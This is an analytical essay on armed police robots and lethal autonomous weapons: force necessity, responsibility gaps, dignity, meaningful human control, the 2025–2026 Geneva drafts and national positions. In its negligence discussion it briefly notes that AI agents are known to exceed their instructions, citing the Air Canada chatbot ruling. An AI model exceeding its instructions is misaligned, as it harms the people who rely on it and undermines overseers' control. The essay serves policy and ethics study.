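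The law professor Ryan Calo told Fortune (2016) that the Dallas police raised no new legal issue by killing Johnson with a bomb on a robot. People accept that police may kill in such a situation but expect them to use guns, so the bomb is unsettling, as dropping an anvil on him would have been. Calo seems right that the robot raises no new issue about whether Johnson was dangerous enough to justify lethal force, but it does change how much force was necessary. As Duck of Minerva notes, a robot that can deliver a lethal weapon can normally deliver tear gas or a flashbang instead. If gas had failed, the police might have lost only the robot, provided that the officers stayed behind cover. They may have had good reason to think that gas wouldn't work, or that Johnson would shoot someone in the meantime. But they needed such a reason, because the danger to officers who never entered the garage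 couldn't justify the bomb.

Police and their supporters make a broader case for remote-controlled force, arguing that in an emergency such as a mass shooting, a robot can stop the attacker without risking an officer's life. Some people would let robots carry only less-lethal weapons, since an officer at a safe distance could use an irritant where she would otherwise have used her gun. *Policing Police Robots* predicts that departments will also ask for robots to counter criminals who build armed drones.

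Critics fear that keeping officers safer will also make force too easy to use. *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (Stanley, 2016), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, names over-use as the organisation's biggest concern, because robots let officers use deadly force with less effort and risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, considers the force used in Dallas fairly reasonable but worries about departments that use robots routinely. It also acknowledges that frightened officers overreact. Neither side has much evidence from robots, since American police have killed only one person with one.

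Both predictions could be true, because robots could make officers less likely to shoot in each encounter while leading departments to use force in more encounters. Protecting an officer is a good reason to send in a robot, but it is no longer a reason to fire once the officer is safe.

### San Francisco changes its mind

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use potentially lethal remote-controlled robots (Los Angeles Times, *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*, 2022). A new state law had made the police's military-grade equipment subject to the city's approval. The police had a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but might use explosive charges in extreme circumstances.

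The draft policy, as FindLaw quotes it, allowed police to use robots for lethal force when the risk to life "is imminent and outweighs any other force options available". This wording is muddled, since a risk can't outweigh an option, and it conflates proportionality with necessity. An amendment on the day of the vote dealt with necessity better by requiring officers to first try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would fail. It also allowed only a few high-ranking officers to authorise a lethal robot. But the policy still listed danger to officers alongside danger to the public, and didn't address whether the officers could stay out of range.

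After a public outcry, the supervisors unanimously reversed their decision on 6 December and sent the measure back to a committee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says San Francisco was the first city to change its policy to ban deadly force by police robots.

### Rules and uses in 2026

Some states restrict armed police drones, contrary to Guariglia's claim in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (EFF, November 2026) that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. A North Dakota bill originally prohibited all weapons on police drones, but according to Asaro, legislators amended it to permit non-lethal weapons, such as stun guns and tear gas, before it passed in 2015. McGowan, in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*, reports that Ohio's governor signed a law in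 2026 that prohibits police from using drones armed with lethal weapons. The Ohio ban also appears not to cover drones with stun guns or pepper spray.

Other proposals leave different gaps. A Massachusetts bill would ban people from making, selling or using armed robots. It makes exceptions for police, including in emergencies involving an imminent threat, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, so it might well permit police to use a robot as they did in Dallas. A New York City bill would make permanent the police department's own ban on arming robots, but it wouldn't apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. In 2024, California's legislature passed a ban with no exception for police, but Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of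 Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that the governor vetoed it. In the US Senate, by contrast, a bill announced by the Office of Senator Jim Justice would set up a pilot programme to review police drones that carry non-lethal devices for active shooters and hostage-takings. As reported, none of these measures depends on whether a person is at the controls.

In June 2026 the EFF described plans by the company Campus Guardian Angel to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The drones would swarm around a gunman, crash into him or spray him with irritants. The EFF doesn't specify whether people would fly them. It objects that demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone may hit the pupils fleeing behind it. The drone is expendable but the pupils would still be in danger, so the school needs to consider the risk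 from the gunman's bullets as well as the harm the drone would do to him.

*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) describes a gentler use, in which Sacramento County deputies took a suspect's weapon with a magnet carried by a drone. A deputy presumably flew the drone. This is close to Asaro's suggestion that a robot could take hold of a weapon instead of shooting the person holding it.

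### The Policing Project's moratorium

The Policing Project, an American group that drafts rules for police, proposes a moratorium on police using robots for any kind of force. Police could not equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person, use a robot in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with one. The moratorium would also cover less-lethal weapons and remote-controlled robots. While it is in place, a task force might study the matter, partly by consulting the communities where police are most likely to use such robots.

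The group considers robot force too risky for now because American policing lacks effective oversight and various rules shield officers from liability. It also argues that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. For example, officers may use force more readily on a figure on a screen than on somebody in front of them. The group warns supporters of armed robots that they have something to lose too, because one bad accident could turn the public against search-and-rescue robots.

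A moratorium is appropriate given the current evidence, but this one may be too broad in one respect. Under a further rule, a police robot should not intentionally touch people without their consent or obstruct their movement, except in search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. Read strictly, the rules could stop a robot from holding an attacker's bat, and perhaps from standing between him and his victims. An expendable machine does both better than an officer. An exception for shielding people from an attack would allow both actions without letting the robot carry a weapon.

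### Minimal force from an expendable machine

Necessity, the requirement to use the least harmful means, has always allowed for a human officer's own safety. Nobody expects an officer to try pepper spray on a man with a knife when she would probably die if it failed. Arkin claims that a robot can hold its fire even when doing so endangers it, which would remove that allowance for robots. He and his colleagues add that there is no guarantee anyone will give a robot this capacity, though they think an ethical robot must have it.

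A robot's expendability can greatly raise the standard for using lethal force. Suppose a spray stops a man with a knife 80% of the time and a gun stops him 95% of the time. An officer who gets one attempt has a strong reason to choose the gun. A robot can be stabbed and try again, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Repeated spraying is then gentler and more reliable than a single gunshot, so shooting him would be unnecessary. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because goggles would defeat the spray every time. If he is holding a hostage, the hostage may not survive the first failure. Expendability therefore raises the standard most when the suspect threatens only the robot.

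Writers on autonomous weapons in war have mostly discussed harm to civilians. Blanchard and Taddeo, in a separate analysis from their work on going to war, take necessity to require minimal force. They argue that others writing about these weapons have neglected this requirement and the obligations that combatants have towards one another. If they are right, an army that could capture an enemy sentry by risking only a robot would have a moral reason to do so, even where the law lets it kill him. That reason would be weaker if losing the robot left a platoon exposed, as in the case of the robot in the school doorway.

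Access to less-lethal weapons raises the standard further, but only if the rules cover what people load onto the robot as well as what it does on arrival. Otherwise a department could send a robot carrying only a bomb and truthfully say that the robot had no less-lethal option. To address this, the UN principles call for governments to equip officers with a range of weapons, and with shields and other protective equipment that reduces their need to use weapons. A robot that goes in first is arguably such protective equipment.

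Less-lethal weapons can cause more harm than guns if they are used much more often. Suppose a city's police shoot ten people a year and half of them die. If robots replaced the guns with a device that killed only 1 person in 200, but officers came to use it 2,000 times a year because it seemed harmless, ten people would die each year instead of five, and many more would be hurt. Each use would therefore have to pass the same test as a shot, including whether the robot could have avoided force by backing away.

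## Responsibility, dignity and human control when a machine kills proportionately

Suppose an armed robot gets the use of force right. On patrol in the town at war, it finds a launcher about to fire on a barracks where a hundred soldiers are asleep. A taxi with four people inside has stalled beside the launcher. The robot has no smaller weapon and can't wait, so it fires, and all four die. Experts who study the recording agree that the harm wasn't excessive. But no person took part in the decision, and nobody knew about the taxi until afterwards.

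Many people would still feel that something had gone wrong. If they are right, more accurate software won't help, because the robot already made the choice the experts would have made.

### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" contains the best-known explanation. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asks whom a court should try for the crime. Spelled out, his argument runs:

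1. People may fight a war only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the only candidates are its programmers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to act in ways they couldn't predict.
4. The officer isn't to blame for a choice that she neither made nor controlled.
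5. The machine isn't to blame, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to be fully responsible for what he does but can't take full responsibility himself.

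If the attack in the taxi case was justified, no one is to blame for it, so a gap in blame doesn't matter. But Sparrow's first premise also covers justified deaths. The passengers' families can fairly ask for a person who will explain why destroying the launcher was worth four lives, and who would have been at fault if it had not been.

The argument's strength depends on the machine. Sparrow has in mind one that learns from experience and whose choices surprise its makers. If the patrol robot only compares its estimate of civilian deaths with a limit a colonel set in advance, the colonel is an obvious person to ask about it. If the robot instead learned from thousands of examples which deaths to accept, it is much harder to find anyone to ask.

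### Answering for the decision to deploy

The usual reply is that the officer is responsible for having sent the robot. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) argues that the person who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that blaming her may seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable.

Negligence law offers a partial answer to that worry. As Blycha and colleagues explain, harm is foreseeable if people could have foreseen harm of that kind, even if not exactly how it would happen. AI agents are already known to exceed their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and no excuse for whoever deployed it. Among other cases, they cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But these rules determine who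 has to pay compensation. A war crimes conviction usually requires proof of a guilty mind, which a careless officer may not have.

It also matters what the officer answers for. Suppose a hundred officers each send out the same type of robot, knowing that each robot has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly killing civilians. On average, one of the hundred will do so. Every officer took the same risk, so if it was reckless, they are all at fault, including those whose robots killed no civilians. If the risk was reasonable, none of them is at fault, and nobody is to blame for the wrong done to the dead civilians.

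That is a familiar kind of responsibility gap. A lorry can kill someone because its brakes fail, even though its owner had them checked the week before. People tolerate such cases if the risk was reasonable and somebody compensates the family. Simpson and Müller therefore say the crucial question is whether the army has distributed the risk fairly, which their conditions on acceptable failures are meant to ensure. This seems right for rare accidents, but it is less convincing if robots kill the wrong people every week, because an army that never has to blame anyone has little reason to improve the robots.

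### Signing for the robot in advance

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, the philosopher who devised the consistency test for moral machines, proposed that a senior person volunteer beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machine did. In return, that person would have the prestige of the post. Arkin similarly designed a software component, the responsibility advisor, that has the operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission.

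Agreeing to take responsibility can create a duty to pay, as it does for someone who guarantees a friend's loan, but it can't make an innocent person guilty. A man who volunteered to serve a murderer's sentence would still be innocent of the murder. The agreement has a practical benefit, because an officer who could go to prison for the robot's mistakes will probably read the test results before she signs, and may refuse to sign. For that to work, the army has to ask someone senior enough to refuse, rather than a lieutenant who needs the robot that night.

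In their 2008 paper "Un-making Artificial Moral Agents", the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller argue that people should think of computer systems in ways that keep them tied to the humans who create and deploy them. They were replying to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that a computer counts as a moral agent if we describe it at a suitable level of abstraction. Such a description might cover what the computer takes in and what it does, but leave out who built it. Johnson and Miller answer that there is no hidden truth about whether such a system is really an agent. People are still settling how to think about these systems, and a description that leaves out the people behind the machine makes it easier for those people to avoid responsibility.

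Engineers can design a weapon to help tie its killings to a responsible person. The robot could record who set its casualty limit and what that person had been told, and lock its missile unless a named officer has approved the current limit. If an army still can't find anyone responsible for a killing, that is partly because someone chose to buy a machine that made it impossible. This weakens Sparrow's fourth premise, since the officer's lack of control results from a choice. Sparrow could accept this and say that armies shouldn't choose such machines. He and his critics would then disagree mainly about which machines make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

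### Killing for the right reasons

Even if an officer answers for the attack, the robot didn't fire in order to save anybody. In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that this is a moral defect in the killing. They also doubt that any list of rules can capture moral judgement, but this argument grants that a robot might choose as well as a person, or better:

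1. When someone takes a life, it is morally better if they do it for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs a mind that can believe and want things, or at least see a fact as counting in favour of an act.
3. Robots have no such mind.
4. A robot's justified killing is therefore worse in one respect than the same killing by a soldier who has the right reasons.
5. Armies therefore have some reason to send the soldier.

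The third premise is about reasons that matter to the agent, and nothing suggests that a robot's estimate of expected deaths matters to it. One could object that the robot has a reason in a thin sense, as a chess program castles "because" its king is exposed, but the philosophers mean more than that.

The first premise is more doubtful. To support it, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but doesn't see the harm as a reason against doing it. When his country fights a just war of self-defence, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without seeing anything bad in their suffering. Most people would be uneasy about sending him if somebody with ordinary feelings could go instead.

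Part of this unease about the sociopathic soldier is surely the fear that he will murder someone when no one is watching. If the army somehow knew that he never would, some unease might remain, but it would seem to be about him, because he ought to care about other people and doesn't. A robot that can't care isn't failing to do something it ought to do, any more than a missile is. The example of the sociopath therefore supports the argument less than it seems to.

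Suppose a nineteen-year-old conscript fires because his sergeant tells him to, while thinking about lunch. He knows nothing about the barracks and wouldn't have asked. If acting for the right reasons mattered a great deal, armies would have to examine conscripts' motives before sending them anywhere, and no army does. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the conscript can at least reflect, and might refuse an order to fire on the taxi when there was no launcher. That is a real advantage over some robots, but it helps prevent bad attacks, and the argument was supposed to apply even when every attack is justified.

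The good reasons for the conscript's shot belong to the officer who ordered it, because she knew about the barracks. If she can supply the reasons for a conscript who doesn't think, she can presumably supply them for a robot that can't. The argument then applies only to attacks that no person had good reasons for. The taxi case may be one, since nobody knew about the taxi.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh their concern about motives. If robots would kill 30 civilians in a town where soldiers would kill 40, hardly anyone would accept ten more deaths for the sake of better motives.

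### Death by algorithm

Another objection concerns the people killed. Asaro argued in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012) that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to do it, much as a court can't leave its verdict to a computer. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. He later added that a person targeted by a machine can't appeal to its humanity.

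The argument starts from the claim that every person has a worth, or dignity, that others must respect even when they may lawfully kill him. Respecting it means thinking of him as somebody with a life to lose before deciding to kill him. An algorithm can't do this, because it handles him as a set of measurements, just as it handles a lorry. Letting an algorithm decide to kill him therefore treats him as an object and wrongs him, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him at the same moment.

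Critics of the dignity argument reply that missiles and mines don't recognise a victim's worth either. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, so opponents of autonomous weapons shouldn't rely on dignity alone.

Asaro and Heyns can answer that somebody chose where to send the missile and could have thought about the people there. They can't say this about the mine, which kills whoever steps on it, but they don't have to defend mines, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The ban doesn't show that states were concerned about dignity, because mines were already notorious for killing farmers and children years after a war had ended.

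The harder problem is how closely a person has to consider the victim. A gunner who shells a wood because an enemy company is hiding there doesn't see the soldiers or think about any of them individually. If dignity requires him to consider each soldier, it rules out most artillery. If he only has to consider that there are people of a certain kind in a certain place, an officer can do that before she sends a robot. Asaro and Heyns could accept that artillery also violates dignity, but their objection would then apply to a large part of modern war, not just to autonomous weapons.

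The objection is also weaker for the taxi passengers than for a target. The robot wasn't trying to kill them, and although its calculation represented them as the number four, a human officer might have done the same. The objection is strongest for police robots, because the man with the knife has a right to a chance to surrender and may want to plead with whoever is about to shoot him.

Asaro's and Heyns's objections might still stand even if robots caused fewer deaths. People can reasonably object to being lied to even if the lie is good for them. Likewise, a civilian might be safer with robots around and still feel that an army had insulted her by letting a robot decide whether she lives. But the insult is easier to justify if it comes with a lower risk of death.

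### What a person must know, decide and be able to stop

Human control seems to answer all these objections, but only if the human makes the judgement about proportionality herself. If an officer sees the launcher and the taxi and decides to fire, she can explain the deaths to the families, she had reasons for causing them, and she thought about the passengers as people. If she approves everything the software recommends, she contributes little beyond formal approval.

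She needs to know roughly how many people the attack will kill, what destroying the launcher will gain, and how the robot behaves, including how often it misses a taxi. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots makes the same point in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which describes users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of meaningful human control and maintains that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without such control.

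The officer makes a decision only if she uses this information to judge whether the harm is acceptable for the advantage, and is free to refuse. If the software sends her 60 proposed strikes an hour, she has a minute for each one, including the time she spends looking for bystanders. If her superiors ask for an explanation only when she refuses, she will soon learn to approve strikes.

Her judgement also has to remain correct until the missile lands. If a taxi turns into the street after she has approved the strike, she should be able to call it off. When the enemy is jamming the radio she can't, so she has to set tighter limits on the robot beforehand. For example, she might let it hunt for ten minutes, but not a whole day, in streets she has just seen empty.

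People disagree about whether the officer has to be watching. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva expert group asked delegates whether control can be more indirect, for instance if a person exercises it before the weapon selects a target. A reasonable test is whether the officer had considered a case like the one the robot met. If she decided the night before that the robot may risk four civilians to stop a launcher about to fire on the barracks, the attack carries out her judgement, even if she was asleep at the time. It doesn't carry out her judgement if she approved attacks on launchers and left the software to work out how many deaths were acceptable.

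With this kind of control, the families have somebody to question and the attack is made for a person's reasons. This meets only the weaker form of the dignity objection, because she never considered these particular passengers. Requiring her to approve each attack as it happened would meet the stronger form, but if she took two minutes to answer and the launcher was going to fire in one, up to a hundred soldiers could die.

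### The Geneva drafts on proportionality

States have argued about the same questions in the expert group under the weapons convention. In a UN transcript, one delegation says that distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack require a great deal of human control and reasoning, and that control is also needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

A provisional draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far the group had got by that December. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, and "GGE" for the group of governmental experts.) Under the draft, armies may use such weapons only in accordance with the law of war, including proportionality. It adds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure this, and lists measures that states should take:

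| Measure in the draft | What it could mean for the patrol robot |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | An officer decides whether the launcher justifies the risk to civilians |
| Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks | The robot may hunt only launchers, in one district, for two hours, and fire twice |
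| The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human | It can't raise its own casualty limit |
| People can deactivate it in time, and/or it can destroy or deactivate itself | An officer can call it off, or it shuts down after two hours |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | It may attack the launcher but not a soldier walking down the street |

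These measures would help. A limit on the number of attacks, for example, would stop a fleet from making dozens of strikes that are each acceptable but together kill many people. But the draft leaves the proportionality judgement largely open. It doesn't define "excessive" or require anyone to set a limit on civilian deaths, and the officer's assessment could come before the patrol or at the moment of firing. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after two hours could satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could recall it when the taxi appeared.

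The draft also uses "must" and "may only" mostly for duties the law of war already imposes on states, while its list of measures begins with "should". Proportionality would therefore remain compulsory, but most of what would make the judgement a person's own would only be recommended.

Under the draft, machines can't take on any responsibility. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, and states must have a way to investigate incidents. This wouldn't fully satisfy Sparrow, because the draft doesn't specify which individual is responsible when every officer made a reasonable decision and the robot still killed the wrong people. In such a case, a state could at least pay the victims' families.

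The chair said the final text of September 2026 requires control and human judgement and details how people exercise them. Austria told the preparatory committee for the November conference that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result significantly watered down but notes that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

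States already read the text differently. Turkey put on record that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an officer could set the robot's limits in the morning and leave it unsupervised until evening.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the September session at which delegates could work through realistic scenarios with questions about the law of war. These exercises may reveal governments' disagreements more clearly than another debate about the word "control" would.

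### National positions at the end of 2026

The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility in the September text on matters including human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law of war but that each state should choose its own forms of it. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war.

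The American directive on autonomous weapons lets the Department of Defense decide how much human judgement is appropriate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Humans currently initiate actions, but the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor them. Its drafters write that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". They also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines but don't supply any.

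A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine, which is partly about the future. But someone who monitors attacks that a machine starts, unlike someone who orders them, hasn't decided that the harm is acceptable. She may be able to stop an attack if she notices the taxi in time, but if she looks away, the attack goes ahead.

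The Pentagon is meanwhile planning a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

Before the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. Austria worries that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. For example, one army might require a person to approve every strike while another might only require a person to set a limit once a week, and both could claim to have a human in control.

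The Red Cross wants the most specific rules. It has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, in addition to the limits on targets that the ICRC (2026) repeated in August. That ban would deal with much of the responsibility gap, because Sparrow's argument that programmers and officers aren't to blame depends largely on their being unable to predict what the machine does. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would answer the dignity objection for soldiers, but not for the taxi passengers, whom the robot kills without targeting.

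The compromise that ended the November conference did not resolve these disagreements. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several meetings that week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Anews reports that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible.

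In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. That majority isn't enough under the weapons convention's consensus rule. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but a treaty without the United States and Russia wouldn't bind two of the armies most likely to use these weapons.
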